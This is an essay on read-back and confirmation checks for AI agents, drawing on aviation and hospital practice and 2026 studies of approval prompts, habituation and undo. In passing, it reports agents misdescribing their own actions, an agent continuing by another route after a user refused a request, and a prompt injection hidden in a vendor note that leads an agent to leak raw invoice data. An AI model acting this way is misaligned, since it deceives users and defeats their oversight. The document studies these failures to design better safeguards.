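On the radio, verbatim repetition works well because the main danger is mishearing and the words have fixed meanings. "One zero thousand" means the same altitude to the pilot and the controller, so a pilot who has misheard it will usually read back a different number.

When a user types an instruction, the words normally reach the agent intact. Aviation also sends some instructions to the cockpit as text. Lennertz and colleagues point out that this removes the errors of spoken read-back and hear-back, but a controller can still send the wrong instruction and a pilot can still misread it. An agent that repeats typed words mostly checks for an error that can't have happened, so it needs to describe the referent in different words.

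Suppose the user means customers-backup-2025 and the agent is about to delete customers-old-backup. The table uses e = 5 percent and h = 90 percent. The values of *d* are invented, except for the zero.

| What the agent says | How the user could notice | d | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deleting the old customer backup" | They can't, because the phrase fits both files | 0 | 5% |
| "Deleting customers-old-backup" | They remember the exact name of the file they meant | 0.3 | 3.7% |
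| "Deleting customers-old-backup, made last week" | They know that the file they meant is older | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| "Deleting customers-old-backup, made last week. I found no other complete copy" | They also know that they didn't mean to delete the only complete copy | 0.95 | 0.7% |

The last version helps even users who have forgotten both names and dates, because it describes what they are about to lose. For the 40-hour deletion, it cuts the average loss per instruction from 120 minutes to about 17, which justifies half a minute of reading. The first version takes up the user's time without preventing any errors.

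These details help only if the agent has looked them up. An agent that guesses the file's age from its name might write "Deleting customers-old-backup, from last year", and a user thinking of last year's file would say yes. The guessed date hides the mistake and gives the user a reason to trust the agent. The agent should also say where it looked for other copies.

A user also has fewer chances than a controller to catch an error after missing it in the read-back. When a controller misses a wrong altitude, the aircraft takes time to reach it, and the controller may notice the error on radar or receive an automatic warning that two aircraft are too close. Uncorrected errors on the ground also rarely lead to a *runway incursion*, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission. Chen and colleagues estimate one incursion for every 163,000 read-back errors that tower controllers fail to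 correct.

That estimate probably understates the risk, because it assumes that every tower frequency produces one read-back error an hour, day and night, but the recordings behind that rate left out the quietest periods. Still, aviation clearly has other ways to catch an error after read-back fails, whereas an AI agent's user may have none.

### When both sides believe the same wrong thing

A read-back lets two people compare what they believe. If they share a false belief, they agree, and neither has any reason to object.

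Suppose the user knows that customers-old-backup dates from last week and wants it deleted because they believe the company's archive holds another complete copy. The agent has read the same thing in the project notes. It writes, "Deleting customers-old-backup, made last week. There is another complete copy in the archive." The user reads this carefully and says yes. But the transfer to the archive stopped halfway, so the copy there is incomplete and the company loses its data.

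The agent understood the instruction perfectly, so this case isn't part of *e*. If *f* is the share of instructions that are harmful because of a false belief that both sides hold, the total rate of harmful actions is:

f + (1 − f) × e(1 − dh)

If shared beliefs make 1 percent of instructions go wrong (f = 1 percent) and 0.5 percent of the others also go wrong, the total error rate is about 1.5 percent. Even if the agent wrote perfect read-backs and the user never missed an error, the rate would only fall to 1 percent.

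When a controller means 10,000 but says 11,000, the read-back contains a number the controller didn't intend, so the controller can notice the slip. The shared false belief in the archive example is different because everything the agent says is what the user expects to hear.

One of Monan's reports describes a similar case on the radio. A pilot accepted an altitude below the safe minimum for the area, assuming that the controller was steering the aircraft clear of high ground. Luckily, there was a break in the clouds. Monan doesn't say what the controller believed, but reading back the altitude wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the pilot and controller already agreed on the number.

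In another report, a crew heard an instruction to descend to 7,000 feet, read it back and started down. They had to level off at 11,000 feet to stay above the mountains, which led the captain to question the controller. The controller said the assigned altitude was 12,000 feet, so the read-back had failed to catch the misunderstanding.

To catch a false belief that the user and agent share, someone has to check it against a source independent of both, much as hospital staff check a patient's wristband. Agreement between them is especially weak evidence when the agent got its belief from the user or both relied on the same outdated note. Before deleting customers-old-backup, the agent should open the archive and compare the two copies. It could then write, "The copy in the archive is incomplete, so this would delete the only complete one."

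## Confirming the patient, the side and the procedure in medicine

Hospital staff can make the same three kinds of mistake as an AI agent. They can treat the wrong patient (wrong target), operate on the wrong knee or give the wrong drug (wrong object), or perform the wrong operation (wrong procedure). *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who lost a healthy kidney because he shared a name with a patient due to have one removed. In another case, a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

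The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, expects staff to check at least two identifiers, such as a name and a date of birth, before treating anyone. The second identifier helps only if it differs between patients who share the first. Green and Adelman (2016), in *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another*, describe a 55-year-old man on his first visit to a practice that already had a 55-year-old patient with the same name. A new receptionist found that name and age on the computer and checked him in under the other man's record, although their dates of birth differed. The doctor later sent the new patient's cholesterol results to the other man, who called to say he hadn't had a blood test.

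Many hospitals print a barcode on each patient's wristband, and staff scan it before giving treatment. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which hospitals with electronic identification put the wrong patient's name on blood samples less than a third as often as hospitals with manual checks. But staff can bypass the check by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bed, and the software accepts the scan even though nobody has checked the patient.

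### Clicking to confirm and typing who the patient is

Doctors order most drugs and tests through a patient's electronic record, so if they open the wrong record, the order goes to the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, measured how often this happened at four hospitals and tested two ways of preventing it.

Staff rarely report these mistakes, so the researchers searched the computer logs for cases in which someone placed an order, canceled it and then placed it for a different patient. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the cancellation had to come within ten minutes and the new order within another ten. The researchers checked 223 of these cases and found that 170 (76 percent) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that the hospitals had 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000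 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital.

This method finds only the mistakes that people notice and correct within minutes. It misses the mistakes that nobody notices, which are the most likely to harm a patient.

The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 doctors and other staff, randomly assigned to three groups. The table's first two columns draw on Columbia University's description and the trial's registration, which the website Syfrah (2010) reproduces. The last column gives the odds of a detected error compared with no check, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

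| Group | What happened at the start of each session | Odds of an error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | The order screen opened as usual | 1 |
| One-click confirmation | An alert showed the patient's name, age, sex, room number and record number, and the user clicked to continue | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Re-entry | The order screen stayed locked until the user typed the patient's initials, age and sex | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

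The click cut the odds of an error by 16 percent and re-entry by 40 percent. The confidence interval for the click's odds ratio almost reaches 1, so its true effect may be very small.

The registration gives the example of a 76-year-old man called Donald Duck, for whom the user would type "dd76m". Suppose a doctor means to treat him but has opened the record of a 60-year-old woman. The alert shows her details, but the doctor can click without reading them. In terms of the survival formula, *d* is high but *h* seems to be low. With re-entry, the doctor has to type the intended patient's details. The computer compares "dd76m" with the open record, rejects it and keeps the order screen locked.

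That comparison fails if the doctor copies the details from the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes a hospital that introduced a similar check, in which doctors typed the patient's initials and year of birth. Detected errors fell from about six a week to four, although the count covered only eight weeks. The prompt left the open record's header visible, so a doctor in the wrong record could copy the wrong patient's details and continue. But some doctors said they had noticed the mistake before typing anything.

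Re-entry may work partly by making people stop and think. A forced pause also seems to help. Five emergency departments in New York City made doctors wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity, and wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch. This wasn't a randomised trial, so we can't tell from it how waiting compares with clicking or typing.

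*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entry took 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) gives a total of 3,281,544 orders, about 3.6 per session. At the 2009 error rate, 1,000 sessions would contain about two wrong-patient orders, and re-entry would prevent roughly 0.8 of them. The typing would take 110 minutes, so preventing one error would take a little over two hours of staff time. NEJM Journal Watch gives a similar figure for the forced pause, 1.5 hours.

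Two hours is a long time to spend preventing an error that the doctor would have noticed within ten minutes anyway. It may be worthwhile if re-entry also prevents errors that nobody notices, but the trial couldn't measure those.

### One record at a time

Confusing names cause few of these errors. Green and Adelman cite a review of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders at a New York hospital, in which only 3.2 percent involved patients with similar-sounding names. Researchers in another study attributed more than 80 percent to interruptions and switching between patients. A doctor might open a second patient's record to answer a colleague's question, then forget to switch back before placing an order for the first patient. The doctor knows who the order is for, which helps explain why typing the patient's details can expose the mistake.

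An obvious remedy is to stop people from opening several records at once. In an analysis of wrong-patient drug orders that an alert had intercepted, 59 percent of the prescribers had both patients' records open. US safety guidance from 2016 recommended allowing only one open record at a time.

A later trial at a large New York health system tested that advice. From October 2015 to April 2017, 1,669 clinicians could open only one record at a time and 1,687 could open up to four. Using the same method of detecting errors as Adelman and colleagues, the researchers found wrong-patient orders in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit. The odds ratio was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.20, so the one-record limit is unlikely to have cut the odds of an error by more than a tenth.

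Clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66 percent of their sessions, so the two groups differed less than the researchers had intended. In the emergency departments that figure was only 35 percent, and the limit made no clear difference there either. According to Weatherford and colleagues, clinicians under such limits reported risky workarounds, such as borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. Limiting clinicians to one open record also doesn't ensure that it is the right one. The current guidance no longer recommends the limit.

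Making the records look different has worked better. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US government health research agency AHRQ, describes a study that compared a photograph at the top of the record, a photograph in an alert that users had to click, and both together. All three reduced wrong-patient orders, with no significant difference between the first two. A photograph acts as an alternative description of the patient, since a doctor who has misread a name can still see that the face is wrong.

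Newborns are harder to tell apart. Hospitals often gave them temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones. Those three babies have the same initials, age and sex, so re-entering those details couldn't distinguish them. Columbia University reports that when one intensive care unit began using the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent. Twins and triplets still share most of their details, and *Risk of wrong-patient orders among multiple vs singleton births* (2019) found that they remained at higher risk, apparently because staff confused siblings.

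### Marking the side and pausing before the incision

Hospitals confirm the side and the procedure in several steps, because knowing who the patient is doesn't establish which knee needs surgery. A surgeon who will operate on a left knee marks it in advance. *The surgical time-out* explains that, before the anaesthetic, two staff members independently confirm the patient's name, the site, the procedure and the consent form.

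Just before the first cut, the team holds a *time-out*, in which everyone stops other work and confirms the patient, the site and the procedure again. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, an article about the US version of this routine, recommends that the patient ideally be awake and take part. The team must hold another time-out for each additional procedure.

One surgeon's report in *CORESS feedback* shows how these steps can fail. The surgeon had marked the correct side, but too high for the mark to be visible when it was time to inject the local anaesthetic. The patient was conscious and didn't object, which reassured the surgeon, who then injected the wrong side. But the patient had already been sedated, so his silence was poor evidence that the side was right. The surgeon credits the team's earlier briefing, and an atmosphere in which people felt able to speak up, with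 preventing something worse. The surgeon now sedates patients only after the time-out.

In a German children's surgery department, researchers tested how well teams listen during a time-out. Over 16 months and 1,800 operations, surgeons deliberately said something false, such as the wrong name, side or allergy, in 120 time-outs. Their colleagues didn't know about the experiment. Before operating, the surgeons corrected any false statement that nobody had challenged.

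The researchers had expected teams to catch more than 90 percent of the errors, but the teams challenged only 65 of the 120, or 54 percent. They caught 77 percent of the errors about the child's sex but only 30 percent of those about age. Anaesthesiologists raised 64 percent of the challenges, trainee surgeons 6 percent and medical students 1 percent. The anaesthesiologists read their own part aloud and needed facts like the child's age for their work. Trainees may have noticed errors but hesitated to contradict a senior surgeon. The researchers didn't ask people why they stayed silent.

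Wrong-site operations are rare, so it is harder to establish whether time-outs reduce them. *Interventions for reducing wrong-site surgery* (Algie, Mahar and colleagues, 2015) found only two studies that met its standards. One evaluated training for junior dentists in Taiwan, who pulled fewer wrong teeth afterwards. The other covered 22,743 patients who had neurosurgery at an Illinois hospital before or after July 2004, when the hospital adopted the Universal Protocol, which includes site marking and the time-out.

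The Illinois hospital had fewer wrong-site operations after the change, and its researchers reported a significant difference. But the rate had been falling for years and was already close to zero. When Algie and colleagues accounted for that trend, the immediate drop was 0.078 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 0.176 to a rise of 0.02. The study therefore doesn't show that the protocol worked, and it is only weak evidence that the protocol failed, because there were so few wrong-site operations left to prevent.

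Like a read-back, a time-out can't expose a false belief that the whole team shares. The patient or a child's parents may know better. Corbally (2014), in *Can We Improve Patient Safety?*, points out that parents know which operation their child is supposed to have, but that hospitals have traditionally excluded them from the time-out. Corbally also warns that staff sometimes ignore parents' concerns about the planned procedure.

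### Orders and results by telephone

According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, someone who takes a doctor's order by telephone should write it down or type it into the computer, read it back and wait for the doctor to confirm it. Writing it down first is important because a nurse who repeats the right dose from memory might then write down the wrong one, and the read-back would not catch that error.

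Laboratories use read-back when they phone urgent test results. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), laboratory staff asked the person who took the call to repeat the message. In 822 calls, this exposed 29 errors, a rate of 3.5 percent, which is close to the upper end of the range for wrong information in pilots' read-backs. The true error rate may have been higher, because the count includes only errors the caller noticed.

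Some drug names are easy to confuse on paper or over the telephone, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. Long-Term Care Survey Alert's *Share These Phone Order 'Learning Points'* advises nurses to spell such names back. If the nurse also says what the drug is for, as in "hydroxyzine, for her blood pressure", the doctor has a second chance to notice the mistake.

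Software can also use a drug's purpose. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomised test in which 28 percent of 120 drug orders contained an error under current practice, compared with 7 percent of 120 with a tool based on the reason for the prescription. Lambert (2022) evaluated alerts that appeared when a drug matched none of the patient's recorded problems. Wrong-drug errors declined, but wrong-patient errors did not change significantly. Such an alert can't catch an order for the wrong patient if that patient has a condition the drug treats.

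An order can name the right drug but leave its form unclear. Patient Safety Solutions' *Reminder on Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2020) describes a telephone order for hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, that was intended for the injectable form. The pharmacy supplied the oral liquid, and a home care nurse injected it, which harmed the patient. Repeating the drug name alone would not have exposed the misunderstanding, but adding "for injection" could have.

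### Using these checks with agents

An agent can adapt re-entry by asking the user to describe the file before showing its own choice. Suppose the agent is about to delete customers-old-backup. If it displays that name and asks the user to type it, the user can copy it, like a doctor reading from the header. If it first asks "Which year's backup do you want to delete?", a user who means the 2025 file will answer "2025". The agent can then detect that the answer doesn't match customers-old-backup, which was made last week.

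A doctor who has just examined a patient usually knows that patient's name, sex and approximate age, but a user may not know when a colleague made a backup. The agent could instead ask which system the data came from or why the user no longer needs it.

Agents may also make mistakes far more often than doctors do, which would make the same check more worthwhile. If an agent chose the wrong file 5 percent of the time, and re-entry took 6.6 seconds and prevented 40 percent of those errors, preventing one error would take five and a half minutes of the user's time instead of more than two hours. The 40 percent figure comes from hospital staff, though, and might be lower for users who habitually approve whatever an agent proposes.

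A patient can often tell hospital staff their name or object when someone prepares the wrong knee. An AI agent working with a backup gets no such correction from the file, but it can open the file and examine the contents, which is closer to checking the patient than reading the file name is. It can also ask a colleague of the user who knows what the file is for.

Hospitals repeat the same set of procedures, so they can decide in advance what to confirm. Every time-out covers the patient, the site and the operation. An agent might delete a backup and then change a payment rule, and each action has different details to confirm. Developers could still write a fixed check for common actions that are hard to undo. Before a deletion, for example, the agent could always state which system it is working in, what the data is, how many files it will remove and whether another complete copy exists.

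## Confirmation steps in agent software

Software had to confirm what people meant long before AI agents existed, because early voice systems often misunderstood them. Smith (1997) reports that one such system, the Circuit Fix-It Shop, misinterpreted 18.5 percent of 2,840 utterances. Confirming every utterance would have made conversations very slow, so Smith studied ways to verify only some of them.

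Lecture slides from Saarland University, which draw on a 2001 paper by San-Segundo and colleagues, rank confirmation methods by how much they require of the user. With *implicit confirmation*, the system mentions what it understood and moves on, as in "A flight to Boston. What day?" With *explicit confirmation*, it asks whether it understood correctly and waits for an answer. The slides recommend more explicit confirmation when the system has lower confidence in its speech recognition.

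Mycroft AI, which made a voice assistant, advises developers to use implicit confirmation in most situations. For example, an assistant that adds bananas to a shopping list should say "Adding bananas" instead of "done", so that the user can hear a mistake. Mycroft AI reserves explicit confirmation for cases such as deleting something, or a long task in which a misstep would be hard to fix.

*A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when the system had made no errors, and explicit confirmation when it had. But a developer has to choose the style before knowing which conversations will contain errors.

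Agent software adds several newer forms. In this table, the user means customers-backup-2025 and the agent has picked customers-old-backup.

| Form | What the user sees | What the user has to do | How the mistake can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation | "Deleting customers-old-backup, made last week" | Object in time | The user has looked away |
| Explicit confirmation | "Shall I delete customers-old-backup, made last week?" | Answer yes or no | The user answers without reading the date |
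| Approval prompt | A delete command containing the file's name | Click to allow or refuse | The user takes the name for a description of the 2025 file |
| Plan review | "List the backups, delete the old one, report the space freed" | Accept or reject the plan | The plan doesn't say which file is the old one |
| Preview of changes | "Deleted: customers-old-backup" | Keep or discard the change before it takes effect | The preview doesn't say that this is the only complete copy |
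| Typing the name | "Type the name of the file to delete it" | Type the name | The user copies it from the screen |

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show one raw command on a single line. Some show only the question "Allow this action?" Plans and previews give the user the most information, but products mostly preview file edits rather than commands.

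A raw command can be hard to judge. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex requests approval for a script containing several commands. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run.

Previews work well for edited text because the user can compare the old lines with the new ones. Deleting a backup produces no new lines to compare, so the preview needs to include the file's date and contents. Plan review can fail when the agent writes its plan before looking at the storage, because the user may then approve a description that fits two files. The agent can avoid this by listing the backups first and naming one of them in the plan.

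### What people notice before they approve

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the contents of an approval screen matter. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the user knows where the contents came from.

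Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's original restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
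| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The consequence statement for the invoices mentioned that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, but not that this broke the user's rule. An equivalent statement for the backups would be "This deletes the only complete copy of the customer data."

More information clearly helped. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. The last two screens contained the same facts, and after statistical adjustment the difference between them could have been anywhere from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The participants were judging invented tasks in which half the requests were unsafe, so they probably checked more carefully than someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

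### When to check during a long task

An agent can make a mistake early in a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when the software should stop and ask the user to check its work. They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including booking travel, filling a shopping cart and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task, but only the final result of the other four.

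Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the results were so far off that the agent should have stopped to ask earlier. Checking everything was no better, and another participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

When something went wrong, people usually went through four stages. They *confirmed* whether the result was what they wanted and, if it wasn't, *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning. They then *corrected* the agent, which had to *redo* the work from the faulty step onwards. All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five trials, people missed an error.

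Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T[i, j] = c + P·V(j) + Σ Pₘ(dₘ + fₘ + rₘ + V(m − 1))

Here c is the time the check takes, and P is the probability that all the steps since i are right. If they are, the user continues from step j, and V(j) is the expected remaining time with the best placement of later checks. The sum covers the cases where something went wrong. For each step m between i and j, Pₘ is the probability that the first error is at m, dₘ is the time the user takes to find it, fₘ is the time to explain the correction, and rₘ is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. The user then continues from step m − 1, the last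 one known to be right. The software works backwards from the end of the task and picks the j with the lowest T for each starting point.

An example task has two steps, each of which takes the agent two minutes and is correct 90 percent of the time. A check takes 10 seconds, and finding an error takes 5 seconds for each step the user inspects. The example leaves out the time spent explaining corrections because it is the same on average wherever the checks are placed.

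If the user checks after each step, the expected time V for one step is 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 120 + V), which gives 25 seconds. Two steps therefore take 50 seconds, on top of the four minutes that the agent needs in any case. With a single check at the end, the expected time is:

T = 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 240 + T) + 0.09 × (10 + 120 + 25)

This gives about 54 seconds. The first bracket is for an error in step one, which makes the agent redo both steps, and the second is for an error in step two alone. So checking after each step is slightly faster. If each step took only one minute, the single check would be faster, at 34 seconds against 37, because redoing the work would take less time.

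In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and Overcooked tasks, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54 percent), and 39 people (81 percent) preferred them. They shortened the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

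The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every run in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed for their agents, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs.

The model also accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. In a simulation with 16 steps, its schedule had just one check, at the end, once the agent got each step right 99 percent of the time. That may be sensible for a shopping cart, but a user who learns at the end that the agent deleted the wrong backup can't have it redo the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Since the model places checks after steps, a developer would have to make choosing the file a separate step, so that the check comes before the deletion.

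### When the agent describes one thing and does another

The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what it had done. In one travel booking, the agent listed the step "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. In the shopping task, the agent reported adding items that weren't in the final cart.

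A serious problem for read-backs is that an agent's action may not match what it told the user. An agent could write "I am going to delete customers-backup-2025", get a careful yes from the user, and then call the deletion tool on customers-old-backup. The user would have had nothing to correct, because the read-back named the right file.

The confirmation therefore has to name the file that the software will act on. The harness can ensure this by taking the name from the pending tool call instead of letting the model write it. It can also read the file's date and size from storage, which helps a user who wouldn't recognise the name. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the recorded action instead of the agent's paraphrase, and checking again if any detail changes after the user approves it.

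A refusal can go wrong in a similar way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach. If a user refuses a delete command, an agent can often remove the same file with a few lines of Python. Zhong and colleagues therefore attach rules to files instead of commands. If the user protects customers-old-backup, the file system can block any program from deleting it.

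### Approving out of habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show whether they review the prompts carefully, because a careful person would also approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything they see.

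Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. In each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

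The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, air traffic controllers corrected a larger share of the errors in pilots' read-backs. If an agent misunderstands 5 percent of instructions and users catch 13.6 percent of the mistakes shown to them, 4.3 percent of instructions still go wrong. The testers could also see that these commands were dangerous without knowing anything about the project, but a command to delete one of two similar backups looks ordinary.

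Fatigue only partly explains why testers let dangerous commands through. Those who had seen few prompts still let through about five in six, so asking less often would leave most of the problem in place. The prompt also has to show something the user can judge.

Earlier research on security warnings found a similar decline over a longer period. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, had 102 people download three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Some of the apps asked for risky permissions, and a warning appeared before the download. People who always saw the same warning turned down 87 percent of the risky apps at the start and 55 percent at the end. People who saw a warning whose appearance kept changing still turned down 76 percent at the end. Installing a risky app never did any harm in either group, so people may have learned that the warnings didn't signal real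 danger, but that can't explain the difference between the groups.

Reviewers of AI-written code also become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code on GitHub. They approved the code in 30.1 percent of the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 percent of the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between their first reviews and their last. Over the same months, approvals of code written by people fell. This looks like growing habit, but Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals.

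None of these experiments measured how well a read-back in different words catches errors. To measure that, researchers would have to give an agent ambiguous instructions, have it restate them before acting, and count how many wrong choices users caught. Hossain and colleagues came closest, but the requests in their study were unsafe because of the agent's earlier steps, not because a phrase could refer to two things. Bansal and colleagues argue for such checks but don't test them.

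### Fewer prompts or more

Developers disagree about which actions an agent should ask about first. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding tools. The table shows what happened when an agent edited files with each tool's own editor. Separate rules apply to commands the agent runs in a shell, a text window for controlling a computer.

| Tool | Changing a file in the project | Files outside the project |
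|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks changes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks |

These rules depend on where a file is and whether the agent is trying to read or change it, not on the agent's confidence that it has the right file. If both backups were in the project folder, Cursor would let the agent change either one without confirmation, and Claude Code would show the same kind of confirmation prompt for either.

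Claude Code used to request approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

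The strongest argument for fewer prompts is that people seem to be bad at answering them. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that it missed. Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off the protection altogether. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged or leaked files that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let the agent act without asking.

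Results from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The argument for more checks is that only the user can spot some mistakes. An automatic reviewer can verify that a command deletes a backup and that the user asked for a backup to be deleted, but it may be unable to detect that the user meant the other backup. Anthropic doesn't report separately how often auto mode catches an agent choosing the wrong one of two similar files. One of its internal examples suggests that the reviewer can compare an action with the request. An engineer had asked for read-only access to billing,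 and auto mode stopped Claude from granting full administrative control. However, that request was clear, so the reviewer had a definite standard for the comparison.

The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of check. Approval prompts cover individual commands, often dozens in a day. The checks that saved time for Zhou and colleagues came at a few chosen points and let people look at the work so far. An agent could leave routine commands to an automatic reviewer and still stop to ask which backup the user meant. With fewer prompts, the user would be more likely to read that question.

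An approval can also cover later actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users approve either one action or similar actions for the rest of the session or longer. If a user approves the deletion of customers-backup-2025 and clicks "don't ask again", the agent may be able to delete customers-old-backup an hour later without asking. For deletions, an approval should cover only one named file.

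### Undo and delayed deletion

An agent has less reason to ask before a deletion that the user can easily reverse. For example, a storage service might keep deleted files for 30 days, or a program might hold an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, in which the agent sees its changes as if they had been made, but the original files stay the same until the user commits the changes. The agent can't commit them itself, and the user can discard them all by aborting the session. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command, so the agent can see what the command did and return to an earlier state.

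In 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job. An agent that deleted the wrong backup would probably miss its mistake too, because it would believe it had the right file and see the deletion it expected. The user could still reject the change in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

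That final review has to show people what happened. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 people found more errors with a diagram of the steps an agent had taken than with only the prompt-based view. Such a diagram normally comes too late to prevent a deletion, but it could come in time if the software had not yet applied the change.

An agent's ability to repair its own mistakes is a much weaker safeguard. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved 129 simulated situations in which an agent had just made an error, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from there. To recover fully, a model had to undo the error, finish the task and, if the task involved a user, tell the user what had happened.

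The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16 percent of cases without help. Telling it that an earlier action was wrong, or which one, made almost no difference. With repair instructions, it recovered in 27 percent. Some of the errors were impossible to fix, but even among those that Dokme and colleagues had shown to be repairable, the best result with instructions was 54 percent on the two sets of tasks that GPT-6.1-sol attempted.

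Deleted items were especially hard to restore. In one set of tasks where an agent had deleted a record that could still be restored, open-weight models restored it in 2 of 60 runs, even with instructions. For nine other errors, Dokme and colleagues could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and each time it was at the mistaken action itself. Deleting the only complete backup would be an error of this kind.

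People don't always recover their files either. Of the incidents whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 31 percent were easy to reverse, 29 percent took considerable effort, and 40 percent led to some permanent loss. YoloFS would help with many of these, but it covers only files on the user's own machine, so it wouldn't have protected PocketOS's hosted database.

Delayed deletion only helps if the user notices the mistake before the time runs out. The agent can make that easier by writing, "I moved customers-old-backup, made last week, to the recycle bin. You can restore it until 4 January." This message works as a late read-back, and the user has 30 days to object.

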